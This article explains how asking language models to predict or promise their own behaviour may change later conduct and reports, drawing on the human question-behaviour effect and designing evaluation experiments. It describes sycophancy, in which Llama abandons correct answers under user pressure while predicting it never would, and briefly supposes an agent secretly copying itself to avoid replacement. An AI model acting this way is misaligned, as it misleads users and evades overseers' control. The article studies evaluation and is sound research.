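# Whether asking AI models to say in advance how they would act changes what they later do and report

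## What counts as an advance statement, and how it can reach later behaviour

An advance statement is anything an AI model says about its own future behaviour, such as a prediction, an intention, a promise or a plan. People who test AI models often ask for such statements because asking a question takes far less work than staging a situation and watching what the model does. The models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text. Research on whether the asking itself changes what a model later does is newer, and most of it consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026.

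In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice exam question when the user insists that a different option is correct. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user's opinion at the expense of accuracy. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would give way. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 for every exam subject, but it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

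Suppose a model is asked whether it would give way when a user objects, answers "never", and then meets such an objection in the same conversation. Whether the statement predicts the behaviour and whether making it changes the behaviour are separate questions, as some invented figures show. Say the model gives way in 30% of conversations when it hasn't been asked beforehand, and in 10% after it has answered "never". The statement is then off by 10 percentage points in conversations that begin with the question and by 30 points in all others. Asking has made the statement more accurate only in the conversations where the question is asked, which leaves it just as inaccurate for ordinary use. If the rate is 30% either way, the statement is a bad forecast and has no effect. If the model never gives way, whether or not it is asked, the forecast is perfect but again has no effect.

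Evaluators usually care about ordinary use. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that a deployed model's statements about itself and its later behaviour rarely occur in the same conversation.

The exam with the objecting user is a behavioural evaluation, a test that puts a model in a situation and records what it does. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities (roughly, what it would succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Advance statements mostly concern propensities, which can differ from capabilities. For example, a model may be able to repeat a correct answer but still tend to drop it.

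### Predictions, intentions, promises and plans

"I will probably keep my answer" is a prediction that can be checked against what the model later does. An outsider who knew the model well could make the same prediction about it. A model's prediction of what it will do in a specified situation, such as Llama's 0 out of 100, is a self-prediction. Self-predictions are one kind of self-report, a term that covers any description a model gives of its own traits, intentions, states or reasons, before or after it acts.

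"I intend to keep my answer if the user objects" expresses an intention. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) takes its definition of intention from the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological account of how attitudes lead to action. Under this definition, an intention is explicit, concerns a specific behaviour and has a clear timeframe. If the model then gives way, its conduct is at fault, but the statement may still have described its intention accurately.

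A promise is also made to someone, who can hold the speaker to it. A plan sets out steps in order ("I will recheck the calculation, and change my answer only if I find an error"), so a model can later follow only part of it. The distinction between intentions and plans is not sharp, and *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* defines intentions as behavioural plans.

General self-descriptions are vaguer than any of these. "I am independent-minded" specifies no situation or time, and a single lapse would hardly refute it. Kocielnik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a card game that measures risk-taking. Their intention item, "I intend to flip cards carefully", refers to risky decisions in that game. The matching item from a standard personality questionnaire has the model describe itself as "someone who is cautious". Only the intention item commits the model to behaviour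 that an observer of the game could score.

Grammar does not always distinguish these cases. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a coding rule that counts both "I will..." and "I tend to..." as predictions of behaviour. Under this rule, a model that says it will begin with the phrase "I cannot provide a response" is predicting its own wording, not refusing. The rule separates such predictions from replies that perform the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, if a model is asked whether it tends to answer in rhyme and it replies in rhyme, the reply may be excellent evidence of the habit even if it never mentions rhyming.

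All these labels describe what a sentence does in a conversation, not whether anything in the model resembles a person's intention.

An instruction differs from all of these because it comes from somebody else. If the user writes "keep your answer when you are right" and the model keeps it, the model has followed an instruction, so we learn little about the effect of its own statements. In practice, the two are harder to separate. Kocielnik and colleagues told their models nothing about being consistent, in either the questionnaire or the task that followed. They still describe an evaluative prompt as a weak behavioural instruction, since models that they asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. A request for a promise mixes the two even more, because "promise me that you will keep your answer" shows the model what the user wants it to do.

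### How a chat model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around it assembles them into one long sequence. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, where a developer sets out the model's role and rules. The turns follow, which are the user's messages and the model's replies in order, with markers that show where each begins. The context window is the amount of this text that the model can process at one time. To produce a reply, the model computes a score for every token that might come next, and the software selects one and adds it to the end of the sequence. This process repeats for each token in the reply.

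Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, lays this out as a causal chain. The token history fixes the state of the model, the state fixes the scores, and the selection of a token comes after that. Selection is often random. In this procedure, called sampling, a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the highest score. If token i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of selecting it is

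pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

If "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and no other answer is possible, a model answers "yes" about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software by convention always picks the answer with the highest score. Above temperature 0, the same model can tell one user that it would give way and another that it would not, even if the conversations are identical up to that point, because each answer is sampled at random. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model "claims" about itself, and researchers who want to know collect many answers.

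An ordinary model carries nothing from one fresh conversation to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. Suppose it declares on Monday that it never gives way to users, and on Tuesday somebody opens a new conversation with the same system prompt and an exam question. Tuesday's token history is the same as if Monday's conversation had never happened, so the state, scores and probabilities are the same too. Monday's declaration can make a difference only if some program has stored the text and inserts it, whole or in summary, into Tuesday's context, as the memory feature in some chat products does. People, by contrast, remember the question, and psychologists have found that asking them about a future action changes how often they perform it, which is called the question-behaviour effect.

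Researchers use either same-session designs, where the model can see its earlier statement as it acts, or separate-session designs, where it acts in a fresh conversation. In Kocielnik and colleagues' separate-session runs, the two conversations used the same temperature, random seed and system prompt, but the second contained no record of the first.

Even within one conversation, earlier turns reach later ones as text. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which the user tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the game is run many times at temperature 0, so that every run contains identical text, and the temperature is raised only for the final reply, different runs can give different numbers. The model's state was the same in every run up to that reply, so no run can have held a chosen number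 of its own. The model may have favoured 7 all along, and Shkolnikov does not deny that models can contain something like beliefs, but he argues that a later report of a choice does not prove an earlier one. The same caution applies when a model announces before acting, "I have decided to stand firm". The later turns contain that sentence and whatever the model computes from it.

An AI agent's advance statement can outlast the conversation in which it was made if the agent saves it and reads it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both define an AI agent as a system that pursues goals through complex tasks and acts on its environment, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little to no human oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe the usual agent as a language model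 inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model information and carries out its outputs as commands. A scaffold's tools can include databases that serve as memory. For example, an agent could write "I will not touch the production server" in its notes and read them the next morning.

### From the statement to the behaviour

Given how the text comes about, a statement can affect later conduct only through the context or through the weights.

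The wording of the question stays in context, whatever the model replies. "Would you abandon a correct answer because a user objected?" describes the behaviour, suggests that it is a fault, and may well look like a test, and all of this is still in context when the objection arrives. To get better forecasts, Blandfort and Pawar tried a version of their question that asked the model to respond with "how you would actually act". In a same-session design, that sentence would also be in context during the exam and might have its own influence.

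The model's answer also stays in context as part of the token history, just like the user's text. Much of the text that models learn from comes from speakers who stay roughly consistent, so saying "never" could plausibly make a model less likely to give in later. There is direct evidence that one answer can affect another. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed the first yes/no answer of 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found that it shifted their answer to a different question about the same entity. This evidence bears less directly on how models act under pressure, because it concerns only their answers.

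The question effect is the difference in behaviour between runs where the model is asked how it would act and runs where it isn't, including any effect of its answer. The statement effect is the difference in behaviour caused by giving one answer rather than another to the same question.

Statements can also enter a model's training data. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on additional data, changes its weights, so a statement included in that data can affect every later conversation without appearing in the context. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour to see whether they could learn to predict it. The models did learn, within narrow limits, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a tuned model's predictions partly described its behaviour before tuning. Something similar could happen unintentionally if transcripts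 in which models describe themselves enter the training data of their successors.

Finally, statement and behaviour may agree without either influencing the other, because both come from the same trained tendencies. A model trained to stick to the facts may say that it does not give way under pressure, and then not give way, but it would have behaved the same without being asked. Kocielnik and colleagues call this common-cause coupling and contrast it with priming by text that is still in the conversation. A common cause is useful for forecasting because it would let a quick question replace a longer test. Blandfort and Pawar build their analysis on a common cause, in which one disposition separately produces the answer and the behaviour. Their scheme assumes that asking does not influence behaviour. That assumption is safe when the weights are fixed and the behaviour is tested in a fresh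 conversation, but it is in doubt when the question and the test share a conversation.

The statement and the later behaviour may not share a cause either. Training may shape what a model says about itself more than what it does, and the model's answer may not be about itself in particular. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama how often a capable AI assistant would give in to the user, it again answered 0.

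The situation a question describes may also differ a good deal from the one the model meets. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement by a retrained version. The question gives every relevant fact in a few sentences and offers two options. An agent in the same position would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and nobody would ask it to choose. The weights are the same in both cases but the preceding tokens are very different, so the tendencies that produce the answer may not be the ones that produce the act. They call their argument preliminary and regard how far answers carry over to agents as an open empirical question.

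In a single conversation, the wording, the answer and the shared tendencies can all affect the behaviour, so agreement between what the model said and what it did does not show which of them was responsible. Testing the behaviour in a fresh conversation removes the wording and the answer. Any remaining agreement beyond chance must come from the weights or from something else the two conversations share, such as the system prompt.

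## What asking about intentions does to people

Psychologists have studied the question-behaviour effect since 1980. In the basic experiment, a researcher asks randomly chosen people how they would act, asks the rest an unrelated question or nothing, and records what both groups do. Because the selection is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance must come from the asking.

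Steven Sherman ran the first experiments of this kind, with students at Indiana University. In one, he asked students whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted that they would. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports that when students were later asked to collect the money, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. For a socially undesirable behaviour, the rate was lower among students who had made a prediction (40%) than among the others (68%), according to *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016).

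Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". The forecast of 49% was 45 percentage points too high for students who had made no prediction but only 18 points too high for those who had. Anyone who used it to plan a collection among students who had not been asked to predict would have expected about twelve times as many volunteers as they got.

### Voters and shoppers

Voting suits this research because public records show who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they did. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues phoned students at Ohio State University who were registered to vote there. The callers asked all of them whether they knew where and when to vote, and told those who didn't. Each caller then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to also ask if the student expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked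 said yes, and the callers then asked for their most important reason. County records showed that 26 of them voted (81%), compared with 16 of the 28 students in the other group (57%). Four students said they had voted elsewhere, which the researchers couldn't confirm, but the gap stays between 23 and 25 percentage points however they are counted.

With only 60 students, that gap is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 47 points by the usual approximation. The researchers noted that the result is not significant at the conventional level under a stricter version of their test. A month earlier, they had tried the method on 62 students who had not yet registered. Confirmed registration was 16% among students asked the prediction question and 7% among those not asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

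The voting experiment also doesn't show which part of the phone call mattered, since the students who made a prediction gave a reason as well. All of them said yes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of saying yes. It is therefore evidence that asking the question has an effect, but not that the answer itself does.

Two larger experiments in Seattle gave weaker evidence of an effect. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) reports no difference in the 1986 general election, where 87% of the control participants voted, leaving little room for the question to raise turnout. For a quieter primary in 1987, the researchers excluded people who had voted in the previous year's primary and compared four groups with 451 people in all. Turnout was 40% among those asked to predict whether they would vote and 42% among those who also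 had to give a reason. It was 31% among those asked only about the location of the polling place and 36% among those asked about a football result. Across the whole sample, the difference between people who were asked for a prediction and those who were not narrowly missed significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. The difference was clear only among the 126 people who had voted in exactly three of the last five elections. Their turnout was 55% and 64% in the two prediction groups, and 31% and 36% in the other two. The researchers had not expected this pattern, and the subgroup was small, so the result needed an independent check.

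Smith, Gerber and Orlich retested the earlier findings in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (2003). J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in its summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Callers phoned registered voters in a New England town in the two days before the presidential primary of March 2000, and drew cards to decide what to ask. One group predicted whether they would vote, another named the most important reason for voting, a third did both, and a control group answered only demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups, whether people had voted often, sometimes or rarely in five earlier general elections, so the Seattle subgroup finding was not replicated either. Nickerson and Rogers, in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (2010), say the sample was nearly ten times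 as large as that of the 1984 voting study.

Researchers had reported that asking people how important it was to them "to be a voter", instead of "to vote", raised turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. Gerber, Huber and colleagues tried both wordings during the 2014 primaries and concluded that such cues may not affect voter behavior (*Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*). Their test reached 11,099 people in three states and included a placebo script and an ordinary appeal to vote, according to Pacific Standard's *Just How Easy Is It to Get People to Vote?* It mainly concerns wording, not whether asking works at all, but it is another case in which a small change to a phone script had a large reported effect that did not reappear at a larger scale.

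Market researchers had reason to worry about the same thing, since they routinely ask people what they plan to buy. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, proposed that merely measuring an intention to buy raises the rate of buying, and found support for this in purchases of cars and computers. They called it the mere-measurement effect. Repeated questioning could lower the purchase rate of people who had little intention to buy. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996), in *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior*, added that questions about buying a car made current owners more likely to buy the brand they already had. The question named no brand, so the effect must have come from something about the owners themselves.

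### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses put many experiments on a common scale and average them. The scale here is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For a behaviour that people either perform or don't, a standard conversion is

d = (√3 / π) × ln(OR)

where OR is the odds of the behaviour among people who got the question, divided by the odds among those who did not. Greenwald's 81% against 57% comes to a d of about 0.65. If half of people would do something unasked, a d of 0.24 means that about 61% do it when asked, and a d of 0.07 means about 53%.

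Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests with about 55,000 participants and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). Spangenberg and colleagues (2016) found an effect of 0.28 across 104 studies. UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) reports that those studies had more than 2 million participants. Wilding and colleagues also included unpublished studies and questions about past behaviour or satisfaction, and found an effect of 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) across 94 tests, on a nearly identical scale. They also cite a meta-analysis of health behaviours by Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), which found an effect of only 0.09.

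Publication bias probably inflates these averages. If journals prefer striking results, small studies that found nothing go unpublished, and the small studies that do appear tend to show large effects. Both Wood and colleagues and Wilding and colleagues saw this pattern. They corrected for it with trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing, adds mirror images of the most extreme results, and recalculates the average. Wood's estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.15 and Wilding's from 0.14 to 0.08. The method is rough, though, because small studies can also find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, for example if they are laboratory experiments in which people pay closer attention to the question.

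In Wilding and colleagues' analysis, the effect also depended on the quality of the experiments. It was 0.07 in randomised controlled trials, 0.20 in non-randomised studies, and 0.07 in studies with a low risk of bias. Some of the difference comes from whom researchers count. People who return a questionnaire about cancer screening, for example, are probably keener on screening to begin with, so comparing only them with a control group can inflate the effect. In the seven studies that reported both results, the effect was 0.42 among people who completed the questionnaire and 0.08 among everyone assigned to receive one. The best current guess is therefore that asking people about their intentions has a real effect on average, but one closer to 0.07 than to 0.24.

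The effect varies a lot between behaviours, which an average doesn't show. Voting is the best-known example, but one of the less convincing. Wilding and colleagues found an effect of only 0.06 for voting, from eight tests, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.61 for flossing, from three tests.

Asking people about their intentions affects desirable behaviours more than undesirable ones. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05 for risky or undesirable behaviours, which is indistinguishable from zero, though questions seem to have reduced how much fatty food people ate in some studies and increased illegal drug use in others. The effect is larger for easy behaviours than for difficult ones, for students than for other people, and in the laboratory (0.38) than in the field (0.17). It shrinks as the time between question and act increases.

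The two meta-analyses differ on how much the type of question matters. Wood and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.29 for predictions ("will you?") and 0.12 for intentions ("do you intend to?"), although the direct comparison between the two wasn't significant. Wilding and colleagues found 0.25 and 0.23. These results don't establish that asking for predictions changes behavior more than asking about intentions. Adding questions about attitudes, social norms and perceived control made no significant difference. Researchers have since given language models Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaires, which include such questions.

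### Why a question might change conduct

Spangenberg and colleagues favour an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding thoughts that don't fit together. On this account, people asked "Will you vote?" remember that they ought to vote and that they sometimes haven't, and voting relieves the discomfort. If this is right, the effect should be larger when failing to act would feel worse, and smaller when something else eases the discomfort. Consistent with this, Spangenberg and colleagues found in a 2003 experiment that the effect shrank when people were given another way to affirm their worth. But a study by Sprott and colleagues the same year did not find a stronger effect among people who care a lot about being consistent, who should be prone to dissonance.

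Wood and colleagues rated each study for how uncomfortable a mismatch would probably make its participants, and these ratings did not predict the size of the effect. When Wilding and colleagues reanalysed the data, the ratings did predict it, but in the wrong direction, with more discomfort going with slightly smaller effects. They still see indirect support for dissonance in an interaction, because difficult behaviours normally respond less but responded more where the rated discomfort was extreme. This is weak evidence, since the interaction turned up after the main prediction had failed. Wilding and colleagues also noted that no published study of the effect had measured dissonance directly and tested whether it explains the effect.

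Researchers sent people a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening, with or without £5 for returning it. In Festinger's work, people who received $1 for an action changed their attitudes to fit it, while people who received $20 did not, since the money was reason enough. By the same logic, the £5 should cancel the questionnaire's effect. It did, as 97.8% of people returned the screening kit after the unpaid questionnaire, compared with 94.3% after the paid one and 94.5% after an unrelated questionnaire. However, in Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis, studies that paid participants had larger effects (0.36) than those that didn't (0.19). Paid studies may differ from unpaid ones in other ways, so the direct experiment is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive.

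Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed as a rival to dissonance, can account for the same screening result. Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have said and done. A woman who has told a caller that she will vote may conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that she is the sort of person who votes. Payment weakens the inference because it supplies another reason for having filled in the form. The two theories differ in what they predict for people who feel no tension or whose views are already firm. Self-perception should have the most effect when people are unsure what they think, because someone with a settled view doesn't need to infer it.

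Another explanation, attitude accessibility, assumes that people already hold the attitude and that the question only makes it easier to recall. It predicts more clearly than the other explanations that, after being asked, people who like a product will buy it more often and people who dislike it will buy it less often. Morwitz and Fitzsimons found this pattern with brands in 2004, and the results for loyal car owners fit it as well. In some studies, people also recalled the relevant attitude faster after answering a question about their intentions, though other studies found no such difference. The main difficulty for this explanation is that Godin and colleagues found that a questionnaire still affected blood donation 6 and 12 months later, when any boost to recall should have worn off.

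Feldman and Lynch argued in an influential 1988 paper that people asked about an attitude or intention may not already have one. Someone who has never thought about buying a computer has to make up an answer when a survey asks if they plan to, and that answer can then guide what they do. Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity, because asking the question helps create the agreement between answer and behavior that seems to confirm the answer.

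If people make up their answers on the spot, asking should have the largest effect on unfamiliar behaviours. The evidence is mixed. Spangenberg and colleagues found stronger effects for behaviours that were new to people. In Wood and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.26 for people with no experience and 0.14 for highly experienced people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For blood donation, by contrast, questionnaires increased giving among experienced donors but not among novices.

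Sherman thought that predicting an act leads people to imagine it, and that this mental script comes back when the occasion arises. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) developed the idea in *When Questions Change Behavior*, with three experiments that varied how easy it was to picture the behaviour. When it was relatively easy to picture, the question changed what people did. For example, people who dislike fatty food should find it easier to picture avoiding it than eating it, so a question about avoiding it should have more effect. They proposed that people mistake the ease of imagining an act for a sign that they are likely to do it.

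That result did not hold across the wider literature. As a proxy for ease of imagining, Wood and colleagues rated how well each study's question matched the attitudes its participants probably had. Studies with better matches had smaller effects. They also expected larger effects when the question specified the same action, time and place as the behaviour measured later, but found no such relationship. Ratings based on published descriptions are imprecise and could miss a process that a careful experiment would detect. Still, Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the explanations they tested. Wilding and colleagues suggest that different processes may operate under different conditions.

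### Oaths and signatures

Unlike a prediction, an honesty oath commits the person who takes it. It also differs from the questions above because the researcher writes the words and the participant only agrees to them. An experiment that compares people who take an oath with people who don't therefore tests the combined effect of a reminder that honesty matters, a hint that someone cares about it, and the act of giving one's word.

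Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) compared many differently worded oaths in a large online experiment where participants could earn more by under-reporting their income in a tax game. Some of the oaths increased honest reporting and others made no reliable difference. An explicit commitment can therefore change what people do, but its effect can depend on the wording.

A better-known claim was about timing. Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign the same declaration of honesty at the top, before giving the information, rather than at the bottom. In 2020 Kristal and colleagues, who included the original researchers, published several attempts to replicate the laboratory findings and found no benefit from signing first. Re-examination of the original paper's field experiment, which used mileage reports from car insurance customers, then produced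 strong evidence that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. There is now no good reason to believe that moving the signature to the top of a form makes people more honest. The oath experiments are unaffected, because they compare an oath with no oath.

### What each explanation requires

Each of these explanations requires something to last from the question until the act. For self-generated validity, the answer must last, or the intention the person formed in giving it. Attitude accessibility requires less, because an old attitude can remain easy to recall even if the person has forgotten the survey. Within a single conversation, a model meets the first requirement better than any voter does, but in a fresh conversation without stored notes it meets neither, so nothing there corresponds to the blood donors who still responded a year later.

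Dissonance requires people to feel discomfort as well as remember their prediction, and acting as predicted is only one way to relieve that discomfort. They can also persuade themselves that voting isn't very important, as UCI News points out. So if dissonance is the cause, people should change what they later say as well as what they do. In a model, either change would show at most that its outputs follow the human pattern. The same is true of the dissonance-style experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because researchers can record a changed opinion but not discomfort.

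The self-perception account requires a speaker to treat its earlier words as freely chosen and as evidence about itself. People know when somebody has told them what to say, but a model that reads a forced answer in its own turn may have no sign that an experimenter wrote it, so the answer could affect it just as a chosen one would. The simulation account requires some representation of the imagined act that later makes the real one more likely. A model that describes in detail how it would refuse a request leaves a written script in the conversation, but nobody knows how to ask it whether it also found the act easy to imagine.

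Reputation can explain the effect only if someone learns of both the statement and the act. Greenwald and colleagues raised this possibility about their own study, in which the callers took students' full names and mentioned that they might call again. If reputation were the main cause, questions asked in person or by phone should have a larger effect than written ones. Wood and colleagues found almost identical average effects for the two, 0.22 and 0.24. Wilding and colleagues found a larger effect for face-to-face questions (0.23) than for posted ones (0.06), but the effect of phone calls (0.11) was not reliably different from either. A chat user sees the model's promise and its later replies in one transcript, but this doesn't mean that having an audience affects the model's behavior.

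A wish to appear consistent would need a motive as well as an audience, though a model could behave consistently without either.

The question may also change what people do even if their own answer has no effect. People could take "Do you expect to vote?" as a hint that they should vote, which would fit with the effect tending to be larger for desirable behaviours. They would only need to understand the hint and remember it for long enough to act on it. One test would be to ask some people about their own future conduct and others about somebody else's, so that both groups get the hint but only one makes a statement about itself. Wood and colleagues left predictions about other people out of their meta-analysis, so their average can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of answering about oneself. The equivalent test for a model is to ask how AI assistants in general would act.

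## How to measure whether asking changed anything

The voting studies needed only two groups, people who were asked the question and people who were not. An experimenter working with a language model can compare many more versions of an experiment, called arms, because they can run the same model from the same text any number of times, changing one thing each time. In the example of the exam and the objecting user, the experimenter can keep the exam fixed and vary only the text before it.

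A model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one, and a question about giving way might also change how often the first answer is right. The experimenter would then be comparing the arms on different sets of exam questions, which could itself produce a difference. To avoid this, the experimenter can use exam questions that the model almost always gets right, or write the correct first answer into the model's turn in every arm.

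### The arms

The baseline arm starts directly with the exam. How often the model gives way in this arm is the best guide to what it does when nobody has asked it beforehand how it would act.

The filler arm starts with an unrelated exchange of the same length as the question and its answer, for example about how tea reached Europe. Any exchange before the exam lengthens the conversation and puts an earlier reply by the model into the context, and either change might affect the results. Comparing filler with the baseline measures the effect of these changes, and comparing the real question with filler removes that effect. An experiment needs both comparisons. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, told an AI agent midway through a task to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied less than after filler of equal length, but not reliably less than with no added text.

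In the generic-agent control, the experimenter asks how often a capable AI assistant would abandon a correct answer because a user objected. This question describes the same behaviour as one about the model itself, implies just as strongly that the behaviour is a fault, and looks about as much like a test, but it leaves out the word "you". Blandfort and Pawar use such questions to check whether a prediction is about the model that makes it. Here, the difference in behaviour between this arm and the filler arm measures how much of a change comes from raising the topic at all.

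In the next condition, researchers ask the model how it would act itself and let it answer freely. Comparing the results with the baseline gives the total effect of asking, and comparing them with the generic-agent control gives the part that depends on asking the model about itself.

In two further arms, the experimenter asks the model the same question about itself but writes the answer into the model's turn, "I would hold" in one arm and "I would cave" in the other. The two conversations are identical up to the answer, so any difference in behaviour comes from either the answer or chance. Armstrong used this design with single-token answers. Experimenters should compare the two arms with each other rather than with the baseline, because the baseline lacks the question as well as the answer.

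Finally, the experimenter can ask the question in a separate session. The model should then give way as often as in the baseline, so this arm can't reveal an effect of asking. But it provides statements that couldn't have influenced the behaviour they describe, which an evaluator needs to judge how well statements predict ordinary behaviour. It also checks the setup, because a clear difference from the baseline would mean that something had gone wrong, such as a memory feature being left on or the company updating the model halfway through the experiment.

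### Effects and correlations

In the formulas below, P(act | asked) is the probability that the model gives way in runs where it answered the question about itself.

Question effect = P(act | asked) − P(act | not asked)

Statement effect = P(act | forced answer A) − P(act | forced answer B)

Predictive validity is how well statements forecast behaviour, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation. This requires several situations, since a single predicted rate and a single observed rate have nothing to correlate. Suppose a model predicts that it will give way in 10% of cases in history, 20% in law, 30% in chemistry and 40% in mathematics, and the observed rates are 50%, 40%, 70% and 60%. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

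r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the prediction for subject i, yᵢ is the observed rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Each product in the top line is positive if the prediction and observation are both above or both below their averages. In this invented example, all four products are 75, so the top line is 300. The squared deviations sum to 500 for both the predictions and the observations, so the bottom line is 500 and r is 0.6. r ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

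An r of 0.6 would indicate a respectable forecast of which subjects are riskier, but the predictions are 30 percentage points too low on average. Pearson's r doesn't measure this kind of error, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average size of the errors and whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low.

If the model gives the same prediction everywhere, as Llama did when it answered 0 for every exam subject, the formula's denominator is zero and r is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count these cases as a score of zero in their averages because identical predictions don't show which situations are worse. They also estimate how high r could go for a perfect predictor. Observed rates vary by chance, so even a model that knew its own tendencies perfectly would score below 1.

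The meaning of r also depends on what varies. Blandfort and Pawar correlate predictions with behaviour across situations, such as exam subjects. Kocielnik and colleagues keep the task the same and correlate across about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. A high correlation in the second case means that a model's statements and behaviour shift together when its settings change, but not that the model can distinguish a risky situation from a safe one.

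The question effect, the statement effect and predictive validity can each occur without the others. If a model gives way in 40% of unasked runs and in 28% of asked runs, whichever answer the experimenter writes in, there is a question effect but no statement effect. Suppose instead that the model gives way in 25% of runs after "I would hold" and 55% after "I would cave", and that it freely gives each answer half the time. If its own answers have the same effect as the experimenter's, it gives way in 40% of asked runs, the same as in unasked runs. The statement effect is then 30 percentage points, but the question effect is zero. Predictive validity requires neither effect, since a model could, in a separate conversation, correctly rank the exam subjects by how often it gives way. Asking could also reduce giving way by the same amount in every subject while the model answers 0 for all of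 them, which leaves no correlation to calculate.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Each arm has 400 runs, and for now each run counts as an independent observation. The model gives way in 40% of runs without a question, 28% after the question about itself, 30% after the question about AI assistants in general, 25% after a forced answer of "I would hold" and 45% after a forced answer of "I would cave". To keep the example short, assume that filler makes no difference.

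For two arms with rates p₁ and p₂ and n runs each, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the question effect, the difference is 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12. The standard error is 0.033, and 1.96 times that is 0.065, so the 95% interval runs from −18.5 to −5.5 percentage points. The other comparisons use the same calculation.

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
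|---|---|---|
| Question about itself minus no question | −12 | −18.5 to −5.5 |
| Question about AI assistants minus no question | −10 | −16.6 to −3.4 |
| Question about itself minus question about AI assistants | −2 | −8.3 to +4.3 |
| Forced "I would hold" minus forced "I would cave" | −20 | −26.5 to −13.5 |

Asking the model about itself clearly reduced how often it gave way, by 12 points. Asking about AI assistants in general produced a 10-point reduction, so most of the effect did not require the model to commit itself to standing firm. The remaining 2 points could easily be due to chance, though the interval allows for a self-specific effect of up to 8 points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would require about 8,000 runs in each arm.

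The forced answers make this harder to interpret. Their 20-point statement effect shows that the answer can matter a lot, so commitment may have played a part after all. If the model freely answers "I would hold" in 85% of runs and "I would cave" in the rest, and free answers work like forced ones, the expected rate is 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 45% = 28%, exactly the rate in the asked runs. This is consistent with commitment but doesn't prove it, because a reply such as "a capable assistant would hold" is also text in the model's own turn and may influence the exam just as much as a first-person reply. In that case, the answer would matter even if it weren't about the model itself. Alternatively, the wording of both questions may have caused most of the change.

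Two more arms would help to separate these explanations. In one, the experimenter could force the answers to the generic question and see whether they also shift behaviour by 20 points. In the other, the experimenter could follow the question about the model with a neutral reply such as "Understood", which keeps the wording but removes the answer. If the model then gave way in about 30% of runs, the wording could explain most of the question effect. Without such arms, the experimenter can't attribute the 12 points to self-commitment, even though the statement effect is large.

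### What the question gives away

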